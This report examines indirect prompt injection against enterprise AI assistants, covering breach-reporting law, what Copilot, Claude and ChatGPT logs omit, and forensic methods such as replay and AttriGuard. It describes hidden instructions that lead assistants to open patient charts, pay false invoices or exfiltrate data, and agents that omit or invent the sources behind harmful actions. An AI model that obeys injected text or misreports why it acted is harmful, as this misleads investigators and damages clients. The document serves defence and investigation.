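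New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, Part 500, covers banks, insurers and others licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services. For five years, they must keep records that allow them to reconstruct material financial transactions. They must also keep, for three years, audit trails designed to detect and respond to cyber events that could materially harm their normal operations.

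Part 500 defines a cybersecurity event as any attempt, successful or not, to gain unauthorised access to an information system or to disrupt or misuse it. An injection fits easily, since a hidden instruction that makes an assistant pay a false invoice is misuse even though nobody broke in. The reporting duty is narrower. The company must notify the department within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, but only if the event:

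- requires notice to another government body;
- is reasonably likely to cause material harm to a material part of normal operations; or
- puts ransomware in a material part of the company's systems.

For a quiet data theft, the duty in New York may therefore depend on whether some other law requires a report.

More than twenty other states have adopted versions of a model law for insurers. The model law requires an insurer to notify the state commissioner of certain cybersecurity events within 72 hours and to keep records of all cybersecurity events for at least five years.

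Regulation S-P is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) privacy rule for brokers, investment advisers and funds. The SEC amended it in 2024 to require firms to have a programme for detecting and responding to unauthorised access to, or use of, customer information. Larger firms had to comply by December 3, 2025 and smaller ones by June 3, 2026, according to the annual oversight report of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American broker-dealers (FINRA, 2025).

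Under the amended rule, a firm must notify affected customers within 30 days of becoming aware that someone has accessed or used their information without authorisation, or is reasonably likely to have done so. It need not notify them if a reasonable investigation shows that harmful use is not reasonably likely. If it cannot identify which customers were affected, it must notify everyone whose sensitive information is on the system involved, except those it can reasonably rule out. A broker whose assistant can search every client file therefore has a strong financial reason to record which files the assistant opens.

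Books-and-records rules also require broker-dealers to keep business communications for three years and certain core financial records for six. An email that an assistant sends to a client counts as a business communication, just as if a broker had written it. The email that contained the hidden instruction may count as well. The rules are less clear about questions that employees type into an assistant and drafts that nobody sends. They also do not explicitly require firms to keep the text as the model received it, which can differ from what a person sees on the screen.

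### What FINRA and the OCC tell firms about AI

FINRA found that its member firms use generative AI most often to summarise documents and extract information from them, so many of these tools could encounter instructions hidden in documents during ordinary work. Its report suggests that firms monitor prompts, responses and outputs, which may include storing prompt and output logs and tracking which model version was used and when.

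In the report, FINRA also warns that AI agents may act beyond what the user intended or had authority to allow, and that multi-step tasks can be hard to trace afterwards. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, track its actions and decisions, and restrict what it can do.

These are suggestions, and FINRA states that the report creates no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones. In *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the law firm Debevoise nevertheless refers to FINRA's "expanded expectations". Examiners will probably ask about these practices, but a firm would not break a rule solely by lacking prompt logs.

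A firm could also follow FINRA's suggestion and still miss an injection. If its prompt log contains only what the employee typed, the log will show an innocent request and an odd response, but not the hidden instruction that arrived in the retrieved content. FINRA does not list retrieved content separately.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. On November 4, 2026, it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for what earlier documents called artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary AI office assistants.

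One of the framework's sixteen components is "Documentation & Auditability". The OCC groups it with testing, vendor risk and internal audit under "Assurance", a pillar meant to provide evidence that a bank's controls continue to work. Such evidence would help a bank in an examination, but it would not establish what an assistant read at a particular time.

Other components are more relevant to the evidence an investigator needs. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the data-governance component has banks consider the data an AI system creates, including prompts, outputs and logs, as well as the data they feed into it. Banks may also treat the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of its attack surface, meaning the ways an attacker could reach or misuse it. The OCC gives the example that a simple agent with authority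 to start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

The OCC framework does not bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that it creates no enforceable standard and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. It will influence banks through examiners' questions, and state guidance will probably do the same. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers in September. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) describes federal examiners asking about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in every routine examination. A bank that cannot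 answer these questions may face criticism, but any formal action would have to rest on existing law, such as the duty to operate safely and soundly.

### Client confidentiality at law firms

American lawyers follow their own state's rules of conduct, most of which draw on the American Bar Association's model rules. The model rules require lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to, or disclosure of, client information, but do not require them to keep a particular log.

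The Association's *Formal Opinion 483* (2018) is the leading guidance on what a lawyer must do after a data breach. A lawyer who detects or suspects a breach should act promptly to stop it and make reasonable efforts to find out what happened, including which files the intruder reached. The lawyer must then tell current clients if their material confidential information was, or may well have been, accessed, disclosed or lost. The notice must give the client enough information to decide what to do next. The opinion sets no fixed deadline.

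Whether a law firm must notify a client depends on whether the information was material to that client, so a single document can be enough. The opinion has no equivalent of HIPAA's 500-person threshold and does not require any disruption. A law firm whose AI assistant sent one page of settlement advice to the other side would have to tell the client, while a bank that lost a single page might have nothing to report under the 36-hour rule. The opinion is advisory, but state disciplinary authorities often look to such opinions when they interpret their own rules. Law firms that hold personal data must also comply with the GDPR or state breach laws.

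### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer than the other laws to requiring records of how an AI system behaves. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help identify risks and monitor their operation. The provider that develops the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Banks can keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

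Many of the workflows in which injections occur fall outside the Act's high-risk category. The Act's list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, price life or health insurance for individuals, screen job applicants or triage emergency patients. An assistant that scores CVs is therefore normally covered. Tools that summarise an employee's inbox or a law firm's contracts normally are not, although a court's tool for researching and applying the law may be. Scoring a company for a loan is also outside the list, because the credit entry covers only natural persons. A hospital assistant that is not on the list may still be high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment.

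A firm that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose assistant to one on the list, such as credit scoring, can take on the provider's duties, including those on logging.

The Act lists the minimum contents of these logs only for remote biometric identification. A credit-scoring log might therefore record that the system read an application and produced a score, without keeping the hidden text in the application. It is debatable whether that would be enough, since the log is meant to identify risks and an injection is plainly one.

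These rules were originally due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026. Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on May 7, 2026 to postpone them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A provisional agreement does not change the law by itself. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package* had warned in February that the duties for listed uses would apply from August 2026 unless the institutions acted quickly. A firm that relies on the later dates should confirm them in the EU's Official Journal.

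### The deadlines compared

| Rule | Reportable event | Clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, 500 or more people | Breach, unless the hospital shows a low probability of compromise | Discovery, or when reasonable diligence would have revealed it | 60 days for patients and HHS, and for the media if over 500 live in one state |
| HIPAA, fewer than 500 | Same | Same | 60 days for patients; for HHS, 60 days after the calendar year ends |
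| GDPR | Personal data breach, unless risk is unlikely | Awareness | 72 hours |
| DORA | Major technology incident | Classification and awareness | 4 hours after classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness; further reports later |
| US banking rule | Harm with actual or likely material disruption | Determination | 36 hours |
| New York Part 500 | Event reportable elsewhere, likely material harm, or ransomware | Determination | 72 hours |
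| Regulation S-P | Actual or likely unauthorised access or use, unless harmful use is unlikely | Awareness | 30 days for customers |
| *Formal Opinion 483* | Actual or suspected compromise of material client information | Knowledge of the breach | Prompt notice, no fixed limit |

A single injection can trigger several of these reporting deadlines. A European bank may have to report the same theft under both DORA and the GDPR, to different authorities and with different facts in each report.

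### Data that entered the context but may never have left

Suppose a hidden instruction in a referral letter makes a hospital's assistant open forty other patients' charts. The assistant then refuses to send them anywhere, or an allow list blocks the transfer. The charts are in the model's context for a few seconds, and as far as anyone knows, no outsider receives them.

Under HIPAA, access to patient records caused by an injected instruction may be a presumed breach even if nothing is disclosed, because the definition covers access and use as well as disclosure. HHS has said that using more patient data than a task needs can also qualify. An exception applies to unintentional access by staff acting in good faith and within their authority, provided no further improper use follows. It would cover a nurse who opens the wrong chart, but it is unclear whether it would cover software that opened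 forty charts in a specialist's name on an outsider's instructions.

If the exception does not apply, the hospital must assess the four factors. A complete record of the assistant's tool calls and outgoing requests could show that nobody outside acquired the data, which would be a good argument that the probability of compromise is low. With only the access log, the hospital can tell that someone or something opened forty charts under the specialist's login, but not what happened next. It may then have to notify all forty patients even if their data was never exposed.

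Under the GDPR, the firm must also decide whether its own assistant's access was "unauthorised". The specialist had permission to open the charts, and the assistant used that permission. The access was probably still unauthorised, because an outsider asked for it and neither the specialist nor the hospital did. But if the data stayed inside the hospital, the risk to patients may be low enough that the hospital only has to document the breach. It would still need evidence that the risk was low.

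DORA's test of successful, malicious and unauthorised access has the same weakness. It fits an intruder who uses a stolen password, but in an injection the login is genuine and every permission check can pass. If an outsider ended up with client data, a bank would have little chance of persuading its supervisor that no unauthorised access occurred, but it would have a better argument if the outsider only influenced what the assistant did.

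Some injections compromise no confidential data. In the demonstration at Bunq, the assistant showed a customer a false security notice inside the bank's app. Until the customer acted on it, the bank might have had no personal data breach to report under the GDPR, and it had suffered no disruption. A false invoice payment is fraud, which has its own reporting rules, but it may fall outside every data-breach law in the table. A contract summary that omits a liability clause is even harder to classify, because it changes the lawyer's understanding but not the contract. A false statement stored in a patient's record may count as "alteration" under the GDPR.

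Reporting deadlines also depend on facts that a vendor may hold. If the vendor's server made the outgoing request, as in the image attacks on Copilot, the customer may first learn of a theft from the vendor. Under Regulation S-P, firms must ensure that service providers tell them of a breach within 72 hours. The GDPR requires processors to notify their customers without undue delay. HIPAA gives a business associate up to 60 days to notify a hospital. The hospital's own 60 days to notify patients usually start when it hears from the vendor, unless the vendor is legally its agent. Patients could therefore wait almost four months for a letter without either organisation exceeding its 60-day limit.

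## What product logs record and what they leave out

An assistant's vendor decides what evidence a firm will have after a suspected injection. Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's Claude for large organisations, both keep an activity log and store text separately, but neither saves a complete copy of what the model read.

### Copilot's audit record

Microsoft creates an audit record whenever somebody uses Copilot, as long as the organisation has auditing switched on. A record usually covers one prompt and the response to it. It identifies the employee, the time and the program, such as Word or Outlook, and it can include the version of the model that answered. It also lists the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed for the answer. These fields matter most after a suspected injection:

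| Field | What it holds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name, ID and SiteUrl | Which resource Copilot accessed and where it is stored | What the resource said at the time |
| SensitivityLabelId | The resource's confidentiality label | Whether an unlabelled file was confidential |
| Action | Whether Copilot read, created or modified it | Which passage Copilot used or changed |
| PolicyDetails | The policy that blocked or restricted access | Whether a policy should have applied and failed |
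| Status | Whether the action succeeded | Why Copilot attempted it |
| XPIADetected | Whether Microsoft detected an injection in the resource | Whether it missed one |
| Messages | ID numbers for the prompt and response, and a flag for jailbreak attempts | The text of either message |

If instructions injected into a referral letter made Copilot open forty other patients' files, the record would name the letter and the files but not show why Copilot opened them. Unless Microsoft had detected the injection, the letter would be marked "Read", just like the forty files.

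XPIA stands for "cross prompt injection attack", Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. The flag applies to a particular resource, so a positive result leads an investigator to the suspect document. A negative result is much less useful, because a harmless document and one whose injected instruction got past the detector both have the value "false". Attacks that do damage are also more likely to be ones the detector missed.

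The jailbreak flag applies only to what the employee typed, so a security team that searches for that flag alone will probably miss an indirect attack.

Microsoft fills in the PolicyDetails field when a policy blocks or restricts access. A rule that silently fails, as in the CW1226324 fault, would presumably leave the field empty. A firm can still look for such failures by searching for labelled files that Copilot read despite a rule that should have stopped it.

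The log is least complete on what data left the firm. It records whether Copilot searched the web through Bing, but the common fields that Microsoft documents don't include the search terms or the addresses that a browser contacted while displaying the answer. After an attack like EchoLeak, the log would show that Copilot read an email and produced a response, but not the image request that carried the data out.

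Microsoft keeps audit data for up to 180 days, or up to 365 days for customers with an E5 licence, according to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026). Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, logs administrators' changes to Copilot agents, such as publishing, updating or removing one. These logs help an investigator check whether someone altered an agent before an incident.

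### Where Microsoft keeps the text

The message IDs in the audit record refer to text that Microsoft stores elsewhere. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes compliance records in the employee's own mailbox, which hold the interaction and a list of the files Copilot consulted. Part of the text is in Base64, a standard encoding that is unreadable as stored but easy to decode. Administrators can also retrieve interactions through Microsoft's Graph programming interface. Purview's Activity Explorer displays prompts and responses too, depending on the viewer's permissions and the firm's policies. An analyst who can search the audit log may therefore need a colleague's help to read the text itself.

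Even with that help, the investigator has only the employee's question, Copilot's answer and a list of files. She has to open the files to find a hidden instruction. The fields Microsoft describes for each resource do not include a version number, so she must check separately whether a shared document has changed since Copilot read it. Someone who planted an instruction in a document they can edit could remove it before she opens the file.

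Keeping these records also creates a legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a record shows Copilot accessed a file, an opponent in a lawsuit may demand the file, arguing that it could be relevant. If an injection made Copilot open forty unrelated files, an opponent could therefore demand all forty.

### What a firm can claim when its log had gaps

Until a fix in August 2025, Copilot's audit log could omit some files that Copilot had used. Office 365 for IT Pros ran a single test after the fix and found the expected files in the log, but the test covered only new entries.

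If a log entry from the affected period shows that Copilot read a file, the firm can rely on it, because the fault left entries out and there is no suggestion that it invented any. The firm cannot rely on a missing entry to show that Copilot did not open the Smith file. It can say only that the log has no entry for that file and could omit files at that time. This is a serious loss because firms often consult a log to rule something out. A hospital has to demonstrate a low probability of compromise, and a broker may leave out only the customers it can reasonably exclude, so a gap in the log tends to mean more notification letters.

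Other evidence can partly fill this gap. If a stored answer quotes a sentence from the Smith file, Copilot evidently had the text, even if the audit record doesn't list the file. A missing quotation proves little, because Copilot can read a file without quoting it. Outgoing mail and network logs may help show that no data left by the routes they cover. A careful firm would name the evidence it used for each finding and the dates for which it trusts that evidence.

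It also matters whether someone could cause an omission deliberately. If a fault drops one entry in a thousand at random, a firm can estimate how many it has lost and argue that any particular entry probably survived. The firm can't rely on that average rate when someone can cause omissions, because the missing entries are then disproportionately the ones somebody wanted to hide.

Firms may also have to reopen old decisions. A hospital that closed an incident in spring 2025 because a patient's file did not appear in the Copilot log should review that decision. If the hospital instead relied on firm evidence that no data left its network, the decision can stand. Time for this kind of review is short because log records expire. Zack Korman, who had reported the fault to Microsoft, published an account of it on August 19, 2025. With 180 days of retention, a customer who read it that day could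 go back only to February 20, unless they had exported older records.

There are arguments against a vendor telling its customers about a fault like this. An omitted log entry does not disclose anyone's data, so breach laws will not usually require notice. Publicity before the fix could teach people how to avoid being logged. Vendors can also point out that they make the repair on their own servers, so customers have nothing to install. Microsoft told customers much the same about EchoLeak.

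That last argument does not hold for a logging fault. The fix improves future entries, but the customer still has months of old records that look complete, and may already have used them to satisfy a regulator or a court. Only the vendor can know when the fault began, so vendors should notify customers once the fix is in place. The notice should give the dates and products affected, the kinds of entry that may be missing, and any way of identifying them. It need not explain how to cause the fault. Existing law probably does not require such a notice, so a regulated firm would benefit from requiring it in its contract with the vendor.

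### Claude's audit logs, Compliance API and telemetry

Claude Enterprise customers can get records from three places, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

The audit logs record events such as signing in, starting a conversation, uploading a file or changing a project, and can include the account, network address and device. An owner of the organisation's account can export the past 180 days. Anthropic leaves chat titles and content out of the export and includes only each chat's identifier.

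The Compliance API lets a firm's own software request records from Anthropic. Its Activity Feed is another activity log, while other parts of the API return chats, files and transcripts of sessions with Claude's agents. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* explains that one type of access key opens only the Activity Feed, so a firm may be able to retrieve the log but not the chats, files or transcripts. A firm that tells an auditor it has the Compliance API has therefore not shown that it can read what an assistant wrote.

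Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* says that only the customer's primary owner can turn the interface on. The interface cannot recover Activity Feed events from before the day it is turned on, so a firm that turns it on in response to an incident will miss the earlier events. Anthropic warns in its training material for administrators that the same limit applies to transcripts of sessions on employees' computers. The interface also logs requests made to it, so a firm can check who has read the evidence.

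A bank that builds its own assistant on Anthropic's developer platform has to keep its own record of prompts, retrieved content and responses. Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026) says the platform's activity feed covers administrative changes and file events but not interactions with the model.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for sending operational data from software to a monitoring system. Anthropic supports it in several products, including Cowork, a Claude agent that does office tasks using a person's files. The customer runs the collector, which is the system that receives the data, and decides how long to keep the data.

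Cowork sends no monitoring data until an administrator enters a collector's address. After that, current versions by default send events without the text of prompts, responses or tool inputs, as Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains. Some older versions include the text unless the administrator turns it off, so two employees' laptops can produce different evidence of the same task. The administrator can choose to include the text for sessions started from the desktop app, but sessions started on the web or a phone send only metadata.

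Metadata can itself be confidential. Cowork's events always include the user's email address and the paths of connected folders, which at a law firm may well contain client names. Unlike Cowork, Claude's add-ins for Word, Outlook, Excel and PowerPoint send prompt text and tool inputs and outputs by default once a customer sets up a custom collector, according to Anthropic. A firm that uses both Cowork and the add-ins should check the settings for each before relying on either.

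Telemetry is the best of the three for finding out who approved an action. For each tool call, Cowork reports whether the user approved it, rejected it, or had already given permission for it to run automatically. Cowork can also run in a mode where an automated classifier decides whether to allow a call, and newer versions report the classifier's verdict, according to Anthropic's documentation. A payment may therefore have been allowed without a person looking at it. Each event also has an identifier for the prompt that started the work, so an investigator can collect everything Claude did in response to one request. However, Anthropic cautions that telemetry does not replace audit logging required for compliance.

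### What a Claude transcript leaves out

A session transcript is the closest of these records to a content record. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* says it contains the user's prompts, Claude's responses, the tool calls and the text that tools returned. If Cowork opens a plain text file that contains an instruction, the transcript should include the instruction. But the transcript omits several common kinds of content, and an attacker could have used any of them to deliver an instruction.

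Transcripts do not include PDFs or images. In sessions on a user's computer, a placeholder replaces each one. If a lawyer gave Claude a filing like Elliott's as a PDF, the investigator might find only the placeholder and not the hidden white text. If a tool had first extracted the text, the transcript would include the hidden text. The firm should keep the original file in either case.

Transcripts of these local sessions also keep web search terms but omit the results. If data is stolen through a search tool, an investigator might find it in the query but be unable to read the page containing the instructions to send it. For Claude's code execution tool, the transcripts keep the code but replace its output with a placeholder.

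Exports can also omit parts of long documents, though this problem is easier to avoid. By default, Anthropic cuts each tool input and each piece of returned text at 10,000 bytes, or roughly 1,700 words of English, so an export made with the default settings would omit an instruction on the twentieth page of a contract. The investigator can request up to about a megabyte, which is enough for most contracts, but needs to know that this option exists.

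Local transcripts also omit the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to Claude, and the definitions of the tools Claude could use. An investigator therefore cannot use a transcript to rebuild the complete context and rerun the incident exactly as it happened.

Transcripts can make some text appear to come from the wrong author. A project's instruction file looks like an ordinary user message, and so does a "skill" (a reusable set of instructions for a task) when the software sends it as message text. If an outsider had tampered with either, the transcript could make it seem that the employee typed the harmful instruction, which could affect a disciplinary hearing. Ye and colleagues found the same confusion about authorship inside the models.

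Each message in a local transcript has a "provenance" field, which records how Anthropic obtained the message. For example, it can mark an earlier Claude response that the user's software supplied and that Anthropic could not match to its own records. It does not identify who wrote an email that Claude read.

Anthropic records local sessions as requests reach its servers, so its records cover what Claude received and returned but not other activity on the employee's computer. If Claude runs a script that contacts an outside server, the transcript may contain the script, but the firm needs its own network or device logs to establish that the connection took place.

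### Cowork enters the compliance records

Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026 as a research preview. At that stage its activity did not appear in the audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports, and conversation histories were stored only on users' computers. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, last updated in February, quotes Anthropic's advice to organisations that need audit trails: "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads". The university kept Cowork switched off for everyone and called the missing records its most critical concern.

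Anthropic expanded Cowork's logs in stages. By April, the telemetry showed whether a person had approved each action or it had run automatically, according to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*. The Compliance API began returning Cowork transcripts on August 3, first for sessions that users had started on the web or a phone, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Sessions on users' own machines followed on August 11. Both kinds of transcript were in beta until August 26, as were those from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

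A firm that ignored the advice and used Cowork for client work in the spring now has a gap in its records. The Compliance API does not list local sessions that ended before recording began, so the remaining evidence is on employees' laptops, where administrators cannot manage it centrally. Anthropic had announced this gap in advance, so Syracuse could read about it and decide against the product. Copilot customers before August 2025, however, had no reason to doubt a log that looked complete.

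Several exclusions remain:

- Sessions under zero data retention, an arrangement in which Anthropic does not store the content, have no transcript.
- Claude Code sessions have none if they run in the cloud, use a developer's access key, or go through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms.
- In organisations with HIPAA readiness enabled, the only local sessions with transcripts are those from Cowork and Claude Code.

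The HIPAA exclusion is the most awkward for a hospital because staff are likely to read referral letters in Outlook or Word, and the Claude add-ins for those programs are among the products without transcripts. If the add-ins' telemetry is available to it, the hospital could use that to keep the text on its own systems instead.

It can also be unclear who or what started a session. Cowork can run scheduled tasks unattended in the cloud. For these, Anthropic lists an agent as the owner and identifies the person who initiated the run, but the session has no field for the task's name or schedule. An investigator who finds a strange session that ran at 3 a.m. may have to ask that person what it was for.

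### How long the evidence lasts

Anthropic keeps Activity Feed records for six years. It keeps transcripts of local sessions for six years by default, but customers can set their own period. If an organisation has enabled HIPAA readiness, Anthropic keeps those transcripts for 30 days, or less if the organisation has set a shorter period.

The 30-day limit reduces how much patient data Anthropic holds, but a hospital can have 60 days to notify patients, so a transcript could expire while staff are still deciding whom to write to. Exporting transcripts as they arrive avoids this, and Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* recommends it for customers who need text for longer than their retention period.

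Anthropic also applies the retention limit separately to each request that the user's software sent to Claude, so the oldest parts of a long session's transcript expire first. For example, Cowork might read a letter containing injected instructions on June 1 and, in the same session, send out patient data on June 20. If the hospital begins investigating on July 5, the transcript will still show the theft, but the letter that caused it will be missing because it expired on July 1.

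Transcripts of cloud sessions have no default retention period, so they generally last until someone deletes them. The user under investigation can delete them, and Anthropic's Compliance API cannot return a deleted session. If a user deletes a chat, the firm can still establish that the chat existed and when the user deleted it, but cannot recover its contents.

OpenAI leaves more of the log-keeping to its ChatGPT Enterprise customers. Its Compliance Logs Platform is append-only, so new entries can be added but nobody can alter old ones. This helps a firm that is accused of editing its evidence. But OpenAI keeps these logs for only 30 days and tells customers who need them for longer to download them continuously.

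Downloads can also break. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released a new system for conversation logs and scheduled the old route for removal on June 5. A firm whose software still used the old route after that date could have lost conversations without noticing, because an empty download can look much like a day with little activity. Customers have to sign in to read OpenAI's full documentation of the log fields, so a prospective buyer should ask whether the logs include the retrieved content as well as the conversation.

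| Record | How long the vendor keeps it |
|---|---|
| Copilot audit record | Up to 180 days, or 365 with an E5 licence |
| Claude audit logs | Export covers the past 180 days |
| Claude Activity Feed | 6 years |
| Claude transcripts, local sessions | 6 years or the customer's own period; at most 30 days with HIPAA readiness |
| Claude transcripts, cloud sessions | No default period; users can delete them |
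| ChatGPT Enterprise compliance logs | 30 days |

None of these periods was set with injection in mind. An injected instruction can stay in an assistant's memory for weeks, as in the experiments by Das and colleagues, and a firm may not learn of a theft until the vendor announces a flaw months later.

### Which record answers which question

An investigator usually needs to know who asked, what the assistant read, what that text said, what the assistant sent and who approved it. In the table below, "who asked" means the employee's account. None of these records directly identifies the outsider who wrote a hidden instruction. At best, they preserve the document that contained it, or a pointer to that document, so the firm can start looking there.

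The Copilot rows show why a firm needs both of Microsoft's records, though none of their fields described above covers approval. If Copilot drafts an email and the employee sends it, the mail system's log is a better place to look for that. For Cowork, the transcript contains the text and the telemetry contains the approvals.

| Record | Who asked? | What was read? | What did the text say? | What was sent? | Who approved it? |
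|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot audit record | Yes | Names and IDs of resources | No | No | No |
| Copilot mailbox record | Yes | List of files | Prompt and response, but not the files | Only what appears in the response | No |
| Claude audit logs and Activity Feed | Yes | Uploaded files, but not what Claude read in them | No | No | No |
| Claude session transcript | Usually, but instruction files and skills can look like the user's words | Tool calls and the text they returned | Yes, except PDFs, images, some search results and text over the size limit | Tool inputs, such as a message or web address | No |
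| Cowork telemetry, default settings | Yes | Connected folders only | No | That a tool ran, without its inputs | Yes, including automatic approvals |
| Cowork telemetry with text switched on | Yes | File paths | Prompts and responses, but not the files | Shortened tool inputs | Yes, including automatic approvals |

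## Building a record that shows what caused an action

A log may show that an assistant read a document at 10:41 and sent an email at 10:42, but the timing does not prove that the document caused the email. The employee may have requested the email, or the assistant may have taken the wrong address from an older message. The assistant may also have read a dozen other texts in the same minute. A bank needs evidence that distinguishes between these explanations before it accuses a supplier of planting an instruction or disciplines an employee.

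### Why the assistant's own account is weak evidence

The assistant's own explanation of why it sent the email is unreliable evidence. When asked, it will nearly always give a reason, but it generates that reason from a context that still contains the attacker's text. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a compromised model can invent a justification for a harmful action. The injected text can also include instructions on what the assistant should say afterwards, as it did in many attacks in the public competition.

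Asking an agent to name its sources before it acts is not much safer. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three small commercial models as agents in a simulated bank. Before each tool call, the agent had to explain the action and list the inputs it relied on. Four of 54 runs with attack texts adapted from published research or written as a simple baseline led to an unauthorised action, all by GPT-5.4 mini while handling a bill. In all four, the list for the harmful action left out the input that contained the attack, although the agent had cited that input earlier in two of the runs. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but an investigator who relied on those lists would have missed the source of the attack each time.

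A citation can also be useless because nobody saved a record of what it refers to. An agent might cite "in-3" while the log stores the same text under another name, such as the result of action 1. Yun and colleagues gave logs from 64 cases to two language models acting as investigators. In 28 cases, the models needed a table linking the two sets of names to answer the question. Without the table, Claude Sonnet should have replied that the evidence was insufficient, but it named a source in 26 of the 28. It was right in 22 of them, but only by guessing, and a firm cannot defend a correct guess to a regulator. With the table, both models gave more answers that the evidence supported. Saving the table takes almost no resources.

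### Why a replay can fail

A better test is to rerun the session both unchanged and without the suspect passage. If the assistant sends the email only when the passage is present, the passage probably caused the action.

Yun and colleagues tried this on the one case that qualified. They reran the session twice unchanged and twice with the passage removed, and the harmful action did not recur in any of the four runs. So they could not tell whether the passage had caused the action, even though they had saved the prompts, the model versions and the raw responses.

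A model can produce different outputs from the same input. Setting its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduces this variation, but He and colleagues still saw occasional differences between runs at that setting. They think the main reason is that providers may send requests to different versions of the model or different hardware. An investigator may therefore need to replay a session many times. If an attack works 3% of the time, there is a 54% chance that it will never work in 20 runs, and it takes about 100 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But if the assistant sends the email in 14 of 20 unchanged runs and in none of 20 runs without the passage, that is strong evidence that the passage caused it to send the email.

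By the time an investigator replays an incident, the vendor may have replaced the model with one that resists the attack. Someone may also have edited the document, so the investigator would test a clean copy and might wrongly clear the original. The replay should use the stored text of everything the model read, and software should answer each tool call with the recorded result. This also prevents the replay from sending an email a second time.

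Removal can mislead even when the replay works. If an investigator removes an invoice, a legitimate payment of that invoice disappears too, because the agent no longer has the account number. And if two documents contain the same injected instruction, removing either one changes nothing, so neither appears to be the cause. The investigator has to remove both together to find the cause.

### Testing the cause before the action happens

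AttriGuard makes a similar comparison during the session, while the original model and files are still available. It checks each tool call in four steps:

1. The agent proposes a call, and AttriGuard holds it.
2. A language model rewrites the outside text to weaken any commands in it. A direct order becomes a statement that the text contains such an order, and anything laid out like a ready-made tool call becomes an ordinary sentence.
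3. The agent receives the same history again, with the rewritten text in place of the original, and proposes its next step.
4. If it proposes an equivalent call, AttriGuard lets the original one proceed. Otherwise, AttriGuard blocks it. A small language model judges calls that are similar but not identical.

The rewritten text should still contain the account number on an invoice, so a legitimate payment should pass.

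Let *p* be the probability that the agent makes a particular call after reading the outside text as written, and *p*₀ the probability if that text provided information but did not steer the agent. The "control effect" of the text on the call, as He and colleagues define it, is log *p* − log *p*₀. If *p* is 80% and *p*₀ is 2%, the original text makes the call 40 times as likely, and the control effect is log 40, or about 3.7. Providers of commercial models generally do not expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard reruns the agent once and checks whether it still makes the call.

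He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. None of four standard types of attack succeeded against any of the four models it protected. Without AttriGuard, the two most effective types each succeeded in about 33% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 tries at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of the cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% against Llama 3.3 70B, both now old models.

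AttriGuard also blocks some legitimate calls, because an agent may choose a different next step on the rerun for unrelated reasons. Llama 3.3's completion rate on travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, fell by roughly 20%. The checks roughly tripled the time per task. A blocked call is a good lead for an investigator but does not prove an attack. A firm should save both proposed calls and the rewritten text along with the verdict, so that the result is useful later.

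AttriGuard checks only tool calls, so it cannot explain why a contract summary omitted a liability clause. *TracLLM* (2025) and *AttnTrace* (2025) can help with written answers because they search a long context for the passages that led a model to an output. But as *PIShield* (2025) points out, someone must first detect that malicious text influenced the output. A lawyer who does not notice the missing clause has no reason to start the search.

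### Reading exposure from the model's internal activity

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of an injection inside the model, much as Ye and colleagues did for the source labels. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of eight open models just before each response. The classifiers had to detect any injection in the latest tool result, whether or not the model then obeyed it.

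When given a random exposed turn and a random clean turn, the classifiers scored the exposed turn higher about 93 to 98% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks, tasks or standing instructions in this test appeared in the training data. The share of alarms that would be correct also depends on the alarm threshold and on how rare injections are, so it cannot be determined from these figures alone.

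Evidence that a model was exposed to an injection does not show that the injection caused the model's actions. The classifier for detecting injections in Kimi K3's runs was among the most accurate, at nearly 98%, but attacks succeeded in only 1.5% of the runs that contained an injection. Nearly every correct alarm would therefore come from a session in which the model had resisted the attack. An alarm can help an investigator find the hostile document, but it does not explain why the model took an action such as sending an email.

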